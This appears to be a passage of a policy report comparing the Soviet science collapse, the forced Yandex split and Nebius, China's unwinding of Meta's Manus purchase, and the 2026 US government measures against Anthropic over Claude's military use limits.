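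*State Department Oversight of Science Centers Program*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the United States had appropriated $227 million since 1994 for the Moscow center and a similar one in Ukraine, and that the State Department lacked complete information for overseeing the program. An earlier GAO review found that some of the aid had gone to Russian taxes, for example on equipment.

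A related program at the US Energy Department had trouble reaching weapons scientists. GAO examined 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,500 scientists involved did not claim any weapons experience, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). The department disputed GAO's overall conclusion.

Auditors can count the scientists on a payroll but not the sales of expertise that would otherwise have happened. The closest thing to evidence is a 2002–2003 survey of Russian scientists by Ball and Gerber, which Ganguli cites. It suggests that Western programs did make scientists less likely to work for such buyers. Russia eventually lost interest in the center because its economy had recovered and it considered the center obsolete. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that officials were negotiating to close the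 Moscow headquarters.

### Computing

The Soviet Union was weak in computing even before it collapsed. Borjas and Doran note that its government spent comparatively little on fields that needed equipment, and its researchers published far less on computer science than Americans did. Its computer industry had relied on copying IBM's mainframes and could not compete once Russians were free to buy imported machines.

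Programmers did much better than the factories because they could sell their work abroad without moving. Dezhina and Graham report that Russian programming for foreign customers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year around 2001, though Russia still ranked far below India and Ireland. Many programmers emigrated anyway, in the 1990s and again after 2022.

### How an American collapse would differ

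Soviet institutes depended on the state for their funding. An American AI lab earns money from customers in many countries, so the US government going bankrupt would not by itself stop that income. But an AI lab needs far more money than those institutes did to keep working at all. The Ioffe Institute's theorists could still write papers when it cut its equipment budget to almost nothing, whereas OpenAI would have to stop training models as soon as it could not pay its cloud bills.

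Most Soviet scientists who stopped doing research stayed in the country, and American AI researchers could likewise leave research without emigrating. They would probably get more offers from abroad than Soviet physicists did. But there is so little AI compute outside the United States and China that those who emigrated would compete with local staff for computing time, much as émigré mathematicians competed for a fixed number of university posts. The host country might gain better researchers but produce little more research, unless it could add chips quickly or the newcomers could keep using American ones.

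A foreign rescue like the one in the 1990s also looks unlikely. Soros could support a scientist for a year with $500 because Russian wages had collapsed, whereas a donor to AI researchers would also have to pay for their compute. Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at home and work on something harmless, but a government that wanted frontier AI for itself would pay American researchers to move and continue their work.

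The biggest difference between the Soviet case and that of an AI lab is what can be stolen. Soviet nuclear warheads were physical objects that soldiers could count and guard, and by 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent theirs to Russia. Model weights can be copied and run elsewhere while the original file stays on the lab's servers, so confirming that the original is still there does not rule out theft. The Moscow center kept paying people so that they would not sell what they knew. This suits tacit knowledge, because a buyer needs the expert's help for months or years. An unpaid engineer with access to the weights would have to hand them over only once, and paying the engineer afterwards would not reverse the leak.

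Russian science survived. In 1999 the government finally paid researchers what it had promised, and their number rose slightly for the first time in years, after total research staff had fallen by more than half. American AI research might recover from a collapse in the same way, but the eight years from 1991 to 1999 are much longer than the lead American labs have over Chinese ones, which is about seven months.

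## Yandex: a Russian technology company divided by war

The Russian technology company Yandex was profitable when it split up for political reasons, unlike the Soviet institutes, which ran out of money. It launched its search engine in 1997, and by 2021 it also ran Russia's leading taxi-hailing service and was worth nearly $30 billion on the stock market. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business at half price and kept a few small start-ups abroad. One of them, Nebius, now rents AI chips to Meta and Microsoft.

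### A Dutch parent and a golden share

Yandex was a capable AI developer but not a frontier one. It used machine learning in its work on search, translation, speech recognition and self-driving cars. In late 2021 it had three supercomputers with nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. It used 800 A100s to train YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters, and published the weights in June 2022. OpenAI had built a larger model, GPT-3, two years earlier.

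The group's holding company, Yandex N.V., had its legal seat in the Netherlands, and its shares traded on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange. The founder, Arkady Volozh, held 48 percent of the votes in 2019, according to Euronews (2019). Many of the other shareholders were Western funds.

The Kremlin worried that foreigners could get hold of Russian users' data. The state-owned bank Sberbank already held a "golden share" in Yandex, a single share with a veto over certain decisions, and a draft law would have limited foreign ownership of Russian internet companies to just under half. Yandex offered a compromise in 2019. Sberbank gave up its golden share for €1, as bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Sberbank accepts Yandex restructuring, to sell golden share for €1* (2019) reports, and a new Public Interest Foundation with a board of 11 Russian nationals took over the veto. The foundation could appoint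 two directors and block large sales of the group's businesses, so two years before the war the owners already needed a Russian body's consent to break up the company.

### From the invasion to the sale

After the invasion, Western governments and the Russian government made it hard for Yandex to remain one company. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares in February 2022. Banks and suppliers grew reluctant to work with it, and its auditor resigned. The European Union sanctioned Volozh in June. He gave up his posts and promised not to direct the votes of his family trust, which held the largest block of shares. In March 2023 Nasdaq decided to delist the company. Yandex appealed and won, on conditions tied to a sale of the Russian business.

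Russia restricted payments to parent companies in countries it considered "unfriendly," including the Netherlands. This was a serious problem for the foreign start-ups, because profits from Russia had always financed them. In its annual report for 2023 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Yandex warned that the start-ups might not survive without a sale.

The board announced in November 2022 that it was looking for a way to restructure the group. A month later Volozh told employees that he was leaving and wanted to advise four international start-ups outside the group, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Arkady Volozh, founder of Russia's tech giant Yandex, to leave company* (2022). Talks with the Kremlin took about 18 months, according to Daily Sabah's *Dutch Yandex NV agrees to sale of Russian assets*. In February 2024 the company agreed to sell everything it owned in Russia,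 and some businesses elsewhere, for 475 billion rubles (about $5.2 billion).

Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024) explains the price. Owners from unfriendly countries could leave Russia only by selling for at least 50 percent less than a "fair value" set by an independent valuer. The price was 475 billion rubles, so the fair value must have been at least 950 billion. The Moscow Times (2024) gives the fair value as 918 billion rubles ($10.2 billion), but the circular gives that figure as the market value of the whole group, including its start-ups, on the Moscow exchange. Investors from unfriendly countries couldn't trade there, so the market price was probably already low. It was about a third of the company's value before the invasion.

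The buyers promised at least 230 billion rubles in cash, about $2.5 billion, paid in Chinese yuan outside Russia. They could pay much of the rest in Yandex N.V.'s own shares, which they would acquire from holders in Russia in exchange for cash or shares in the new Russian company. That part of the deal would leave the Dutch company with fewer outside shareholders but bring it no money.

Managers of the Russian business took the largest stake in the buying group, 35 percent. The venture investor Alexander Chachava took 25 percent. A fund owned by the oil company Lukoil took 15 percent, as did the businessman Pavel Prass, and Alexander Ryazanov, a former oil and gas executive, took 10 percent. No single buyer had control. The Public Interest Foundation kept its golden share in the Russian company, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian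 Yandex*.

The sale needed the approval of the foundation, the shareholders, a government commission, the central bank and the competition authority. It also needed President Putin's personal consent because Yandex owned a bank. After these approvals, the banks on both sides had to confirm that they would handle the money. If a Western government had sanctioned one of the buyers before the first closing, the sale could have fallen through.

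Formally this was coercion rather than expropriation, since the state never took the company and private investors bought it. But for the owners, who had little choice, a rule that halves the price has much the same effect as a partial expropriation. The annual report cites what happened to the Russian businesses of Danone, Carlsberg and other foreign companies, and warns that Yandex N.V. could also lose ownership or control if the sale failed. The Bloomberg opinion column *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* suggests that the Kremlin did not nationalize Yandex outright because it feared that more engineers would leave. If so, the company's staff had some bargaining power that its shareholders lacked.

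The sale closed in July 2024, 29 months after the invasion. In *YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses* (2024), Morgan Lewis, the seller's law firm, calls it the largest Western exit from Russia up to then.

### What left and what stayed

The businesses sold accounted for more than 95 percent of the group's revenue and about 95 percent of its assets and employees.

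| | Stayed with the Russian company | Went with the Dutch company |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 95% of more than 26,000 employees | About 1,300, of whom about 1,100 were engineers |
| Data centers | Those in Russia | One in Mäntsälä, Finland |
| Brand | Yandex | None; the company renamed itself Nebius Group |
| Code, models and other intellectual property | Everything the Russian businesses had developed | Temporary licenses that ran out in 2024 |
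| Businesses | Search, taxis, the Russian cloud, most AI work | Nebius (AI cloud), Toloka (training data), Avride (self-driving cars), TripleTen (technology courses) |
| Cash from the sale | None | At least 230 billion rubles, before taxes and costs |

The Finnish data center was valuable. Yandex claimed in *YNV publishes sustainability review for 2023* that the center housed the most powerful commercially available supercomputer in Europe.

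Most of the departing research and development staff had worked for Yandex in Russia and left after the war began, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex N.V. to reinvent itself after leaving Russia*. They took their tacit knowledge but had to leave the code behind. Nebius could use the old software for only a few months while it wrote its own.

The buyers also protected themselves against competition. For five years, the Dutch company may not operate anywhere in the world in the main businesses it sold, or hire the Russian company's employees, with some exceptions. Its start-ups may operate anywhere except Russia and Belarus but, according to the Russian state news agency TASS, may not compete with Yandex's services. The no-hire clause limits how much more know-how can leave Russia through Nebius, though engineers can still emigrate and join other companies.

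### How many developers left Russia

Far more people left on their own than through the Yandex sale. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) estimated how many from profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. He took 15,543 active developers whose profiles placed them in Russia in February 2021 and checked those profiles again in June and November 2022. To see how much movement was normal, he did the same for ten other countries in Central and Eastern Europe.

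| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Showed no valid location | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| No longer existed | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Many of the people in the second row may have left too, or may have stayed and hidden their location because foreign clients avoid Russians. Of the Russian developers who still gave a location, 13 percent gave a foreign one. If the rest emigrated at the same rate, and about 3 percent would have moved anyway, the war drove out roughly one developer in ten. If everyone who hid or deleted a profile had left, the total would be 28 percent. The Russian government estimated that up to 10 percent of IT specialists had left by December 2022.

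GitHub does not verify locations, and some of these people may have moved before the war, because the first count took place a year before the invasion. But the share listing a new country rose from 7.4 percent in June to 11.1 percent in November, after Russia began drafting men into the army, which suggests that the war was the main cause. A similar share of Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, but over a much longer period.

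The tenth of Russia's developers who left had been more active than those who stayed and had accounted for a disproportionate share of collaboration abroad. They averaged 418 code contributions each in 2019 and 2020, against 301 for those who stayed, and accounted for a fifth of Russian developers' collaborations with people in other countries. They dispersed widely, with the largest group, only 12 percent, going to the United States, followed by Germany and Georgia. Georgia's population of active developers nearly doubled.

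Estimates of how many returned are much weaker. In 2024 a Moscow relocation firm, Finion, estimated from its own clients that 40 to 45 percent of those who had left Russia in 2022 had come back. Its clients may not be typical, and the figure covers emigrants in every profession. Some emigrants also kept working for Russian employers from abroad. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that four-fifths of the IT workers who had left were doing so.

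None of these figures is for AI researchers alone. If the most active programmers were the most likely to leave, the best AI researchers probably were too, since they had the most offers from abroad.

### Nebius

Nebius is a "neocloud," a company that rents out AI chips it installs in data centers. It is based in Amsterdam, and its shares trade on Nasdaq again. Nvidia owns 9.3 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026).

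Nebius (2026) reported revenue of $981 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from $146 million a year earlier. About $325 million of this will not recur, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). It came from the first phase of a new arrangement in which partners pay for the hardware and Nebius supplies the design and software. Without it, revenue still more than quadrupled. Nebius lost $37.5 million in the quarter.

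Two American companies, Microsoft and Meta, provide most of Nebius's long-term business. Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025) puts the Microsoft contract at $17.4 to $19.4 billion. A later five-year deal with Meta is worth up to $27 billion, and S&P Global (2026) counts more than $45 billion in long-term agreements. If the later Meta deal reaches its maximum, these two contracts make up nearly all of that total. Nebius serves Microsoft from a data center in New Jersey, so some of its most important chips are in the United States.

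Nebius's capacity is harder to judge, because neoclouds often advertise contracted power, meaning electricity they have a right to use once the site is built. In November 2025 Nebius expected to have 2.5 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, but only 0.8 to 1 gigawatt connected. It has since raised the contract target to 5 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). But some sites are late, and capacity that Nebius had expected from other companies this year will arrive in the first half of 2027.

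Nebius plans to spend far more than it earns, with about $27 billion of capital spending in 2026 and $40 to $45 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue of $12 to $13 billion. Customers cover part of the difference by paying in advance. CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that in the third quarter these payments exceeded the capital spending that the customers' contracts required. Investors are still nervous. Nebius lost more than a third of its market value in October, and its shares fell by as much as 23 percent on the day it published these results.

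### Yandex without Western chips

The Russian company has done well commercially. Its revenue in 2025 was 1,536 billion rubles, nearly twice the whole group's revenue in 2023, although high inflation accounts for some of the increase. It has about 37,000 employees, many more than the group had before the sale. It still works on cloud computing and self-driving cars, as does the other half of the old company.

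Yandex's AI models are further from the frontier than one might expect from its finances. It built the larger version of YandexGPT 5, released in February 2025, by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training them further. This approach saves a great deal of computing time and gives a company good models for Russian users, but it also makes progress in Russia depend partly on what Chinese labs choose to publish.

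Yandex cannot legally buy the chips it would need to catch up. The United States restricted semiconductor exports to Russia on the day of the invasion, and Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022. Since August 2022, anyone exporting an A100 or H100 to Russia has needed an American license. Some chips arrive through traders in other countries, but they cost more, come without the manufacturer's support, and are hard to buy in the quantities that frontier training requires. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using well over a thousand times as much compute as Yandex's three supercomputers provided in 2021.

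The gap probably reflects a lack of money as well as sanctions. Yandex's revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, less than Nebius is investing this year. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Yandex would have found it hard to pay for frontier training because it earns most of its money in Russia. The comparison is not quite fair, since without the war Yandex could also have raised money from Western investors, as Nebius does.

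### Did Russia lose an AI leader?

Russia arguably drove a valuable AI business abroad by forcing out its owners. Nebius expects more revenue in 2027 than the entire Yandex group had in 2023, and the Russian state receives none of it. The engineers had already left because of the war, but the forced sale mattered because Microsoft could hardly have signed a contract of this size with a group that still owned most of its business in Russia.

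Still, most of what makes Nebius valuable didn't come from Russia. The cash from the sale would pay for about five weeks of this year's capital spending. The chips came from Nvidia, and the big contracts came from American companies after the split. The engineers presumably helped, since they knew how to build and run a large cloud and evidently managed without the old code. It's uncertain how much they helped, because CoreWeave, an American neocloud which didn't inherit such a team, has also grown very fast with the same kind of chips and customers.

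The split seems to have made almost no difference to where frontier AI is built. Neither half trains frontier models, and Yandex did not do so before the war either. Nebius might have enough hardware to try, since one gigawatt is about half of what OpenAI was drawing at the end of 2025. But it rents its capacity to others, including Meta and Microsoft, which adds to the compute available to American AI developers. If the United States cut off Nebius's chips or customers, little of its present business would remain.

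The Yandex case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a frontier lab, but better evidence about how long such a separation can take, even in favorable conditions. Yandex's owners already had a parent company, a stock listing and a data center outside Russia, and they could buy chips from a country that was not trying to stop them from leaving. An emigrating American lab could not count on that. The separation still took 29 months. A frontier lab that spent as long negotiating, with its funding restricted and its suppliers nervous, would probably fall behind the Chinese labs.

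## Manus: a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore

Yandex's owners bargained with the Russian government for about 18 months before they could take part of their business abroad. Manus, a Chinese AI company, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the companies to cancel the sale, and they obeyed.

The company is named after its product, an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as researching a market or building a website, with little supervision.

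### From Beijing to Singapore

Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, traces Manus to Wuhan, where its founder Xiao Hong started a software business around 2015. He started his next company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, in April 2022, and its engineers wrote the early version of Manus. A Singapore company with nearly the same name followed around 2023. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025 and grew quickly. Within weeks the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and put one of its partners on the board. By the middle of the year Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore.

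Manus probably moved to Singapore partly to make it easier to raise American money and partly to win customers outside China. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the United States has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI systems since January 2025. The move coincided with Benchmark's investment in Manus, which drew questions from US lawmakers. Zhou also notes that the company was turning to markets outside China.

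Access to chips, a constant problem for Chinese labs, probably mattered less. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Alibaba's, according to Sofokleous10's *Η Κίνα μπλοκάρει την εξαγορά της AI startup Manus από τη Meta* (2026). A Singapore address may have made it easier to keep buying access to the American models.

China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that the company laid off staff in July 2025 and closed most of its Chinese operations. It's unclear how much remained. In December, Manus listed 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and none in China. But Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* reports that Manus's parent company kept engineers and researchers in Beijing and Wuhan after the move.

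On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Its sales had just passed an annual rate of $100 million. The companies never published the purchase price, but press reports put it between $2 billion and $3 billion.

### How China undid the sale

China's commerce ministry said on January 8 that it would examine the deal. In March, officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, reportedly summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this, citing three unnamed people, and The Straits Times repeated the account in *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

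It is uncertain how binding the instruction was. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

In a one-line announcement on April 27, the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, without naming Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

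According to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026), Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In late August, some users lost any data they had created since the sale and not backed up. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1, eight months after joining Meta.

### The law behind the order

China could review the purchase, even though an American company had bought a Singaporean one, because its investment review covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly." Officials can use it when a foreign buyer gains control of a business in a field such as key technologies or important internet services. Zhou lists three stages of review, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, which the government can extend. Officials can then clear the purchase, attach conditions or forbid it. If the buyer has already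 paid, they can order both sides to restore things to how they were before the deal.

The commission's decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in a company. Chambers infers that officials treated the Beijing start-up, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single matter, and based their claim to jurisdiction on the work done in China. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the commission published no reasons. The companies also cannot appeal, whereas TikTok could contest an American sale order all the way to the Supreme Court.

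Officials had other legal tools too, though the public record shows only one of them in use:

| Tool | What it allows | Use in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | Blocking or reversing a foreign takeover | Applied on April 27, 2026 |
| Technology export licensing | Requiring approval before listed technology goes abroad | Commerce ministry said it would assess this; no published finding |
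| Rules on data transfers | Reviewing exports of important data | Same |
| Rules on outbound investment | Requiring procedures when a Chinese company puts money or technology into a foreign one | Same |
| Limits on travel | Keeping individuals in China | Press reports from unnamed sources |

Lawyers disagree about how much export licensing mattered. Zhou, a lawyer at a Beijing firm, thinks it was a serious concern because Manus had developed much of its technology in China, including its method of coordinating several models. Transferring that technology abroad would have required approval if it was on the government's list of controlled technologies. Chambers points out that, for speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces, the most relevant entry on that list covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. Manus sold mainly to foreigners,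 so it may not have needed a license.

The investment review avoids this problem because officials only have to find that the takeover affects national security. They don't have to show that any particular code was on a list. This broad power is probably more useful than a precise one to a government that wants to stop an AI company from leaving.

The order was harder to enforce because Meta and the Singapore company were both outside China. If press reports are right, the government had strong leverage over Manus because it had the chief executive and chief scientist in Beijing. Both men were based in Singapore by then, and they might have been able to resist the order for longer if they had stayed there.

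### What China got back

The restriction on the founders evidently ended or loosened, because both appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. The company is still based in Singapore, but it is hiring again in China, where it had stopped offering its services. It is advertising 11 kinds of full-time job and internship as it assembles a team to build products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Xiao has also registered a new company in Beijing, which he owns outright. For now it is little more than a legal shell, since its registered capital is only 1,000 yuan (about $140).

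Chinese money has replaced Meta's. On October 8, 2026, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined. Press reports put the company's value at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had agreed to pay. The founders therefore did much better than the owners of Yandex, who had to sell at half price, although a high valuation is worth less to them than Meta's cash would have been.

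It's much harder to say whether China recovered the technology. Meta owned Manus for four months before the order and had some access for a while afterwards. Meta's engineers could have learned a good deal in that time, and no regulator can reverse that. UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* notes that Manus has not disclosed how it divided the intellectual property with Meta.

### Travel limits at DeepSeek and other labs

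The Chinese government has also begun to restrict travel by people who work on AI, including staff at labs much closer to the frontier than Manus. The firmest evidence is a set of published border rules that took effect on September 15, 2026. They allow officials to stop citizens from leaving for breaking technology export or import regulations in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes against national security while abroad can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after they return, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Human Rights Watch objects in *China* (2026) that the decree lets officials bar people from leaving arbitrarily.

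Everything known about restrictions at particular labs comes from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites reports from March 2025 that the Chinese government had advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans.

In 2026 Bloomberg reported a stricter rule requiring certain founders, researchers and executives to get approval before any trip abroad. Its story, published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to Bloomberg's questions. State companies in China have long held their senior executives' passports, but such controls are unusual at private firms. Officials reportedly choose people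 by their importance to the country, regardless of rank, and it is unclear how many people the rule covers.

According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel abroad. If this is true, it makes defection much harder, because an engineer who is allowed to attend a conference abroad is more likely to come home if their family is still there.

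These stories are probably right in outline, because they agree with one another and with the published rules, and they come from a news agency with several sources. But a requirement to ask for permission is not a ban, and outsiders cannot tell how often officials refuse.

The restrictions make most sense as protection for tacit knowledge, since most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight anyway.

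### Did the measures keep talent in China?

The travel restrictions must have kept some people in China, at least for a time. Xiao and Ji could not return to Singapore for a while, if the reports are accurate, and a listed researcher at DeepSeek cannot freely accept a job offer from California. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, sees an obvious motive in the enormous salaries that American companies offer. He told Information Age, in *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, that China had done very well at bringing its experts home in recent years, but that these now looked like "one way journeys."

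That is also the best argument that the policy will backfire. Chinese researchers in the United States who might have returned for a few years now have to consider that they may not be allowed to leave again. Bloomberg makes a similar point about engineers in China, who may have to choose early in their careers between staying and going abroad. Because officials restrict people once they have become important, gifted students who want to keep both options open have a reason to leave before then.

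Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that the sale to Meta had inspired others to follow the same path, and that the order to cancel it alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to escape interference from both governments by moving to Singapore. Manus's Singapore company existed about two years before the product came out, but this did not help because the early work had taken place in Beijing. A cautious founder would therefore do the engineering abroad from the first day, which means giving up China's large supply of relatively cheap engineers.

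The Chinese government is making the halfway arrangement less attractive in other ways. China's securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Thubron mentions reports that ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun, three large Chinese AI developers, may not accept American investment without approval.

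Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, because the measures are too recent for a count like Wachs's of Russian developers, and the warnings about founders and students are predictions. In the short run, China will probably keep more of its established researchers. Any loss of talent would appear only over several years, as fewer people return and more young people leave.

### What Manus can show about a frontier lab

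Manus was easy to move because it had about a hundred employees and trained no frontier model. It could leave China within months and keep its product running. A frontier lab would also need to find a very large number of chips in its new country. The Manus case does not show how long that would take or whether a government could stop a lab from copying its weights abroad. The sale and its reversal had no visible effect on where anyone trains frontier models.

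The case is more informative about governments. China did not publicly object when Manus moved to Singapore, and it intervened only when an American competitor bought the company. It is very unlikely to be as tolerant of a move by DeepSeek, whose researchers reportedly need permission even for a short trip. The Manus case therefore probably makes leaving look easier than it would be for a Chinese frontier lab.

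China also did all this without taking ownership of anything. The Cairo Review argues that the government has so many other ways to direct private labs that it would expropriate them only if those failed. It says a lab's use of offshore data centers or foreign capital could provoke harsher measures. A lab preparing to emigrate would need both, so its preparations might trigger the restrictions it was trying to escape.

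The United States has comparable legal powers over investment and exports, but an American lab could challenge their use in court.

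## The US government's measures against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic went to court twice against the US government in a dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how the military could use Claude, its family of AI models. Anthropic won in California in August 2026 and lost in Washington in September. In June, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them down for everyone. Both episodes were coercion rather than expropriation, because the government took none of Anthropic's property.

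### Two forbidden uses

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the Pentagon dispute began and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

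The Pentagon accepted these limits for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

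Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly technical reasons. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

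The Pentagon held that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later summed up the principle in a post reported by MeriTalk, writing that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company."

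On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

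Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

That last measure was by far the most dangerous. Anthropic rents most of its compute and could not train or serve its models without Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement required these companies to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

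### The designations and the reasons for them

The formal orders of March 3 were narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws written to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. The laws are Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both require the official to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

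According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated a company under Section 3252 and had publicly used FASCSA only once. It did so in 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and the action applied only to intelligence contracts.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
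| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |
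| Status in November 2026 | Blocked | In force |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company added new data. In his view, the Pentagon would then depend on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. He later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

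Officials seem to have been particularly worried that an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might object to missions already under way. Before officials acted against the company, Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

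The government has a reasonable argument even if Anthropic does not want to harm anyone, because a commander who relies on Claude needs to know in advance that it will do the job. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even without intending sabotage. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington.

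### The judgment in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the measures. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On August 27, she decided the case in Anthropic's favor on nearly every claim, without a trial.

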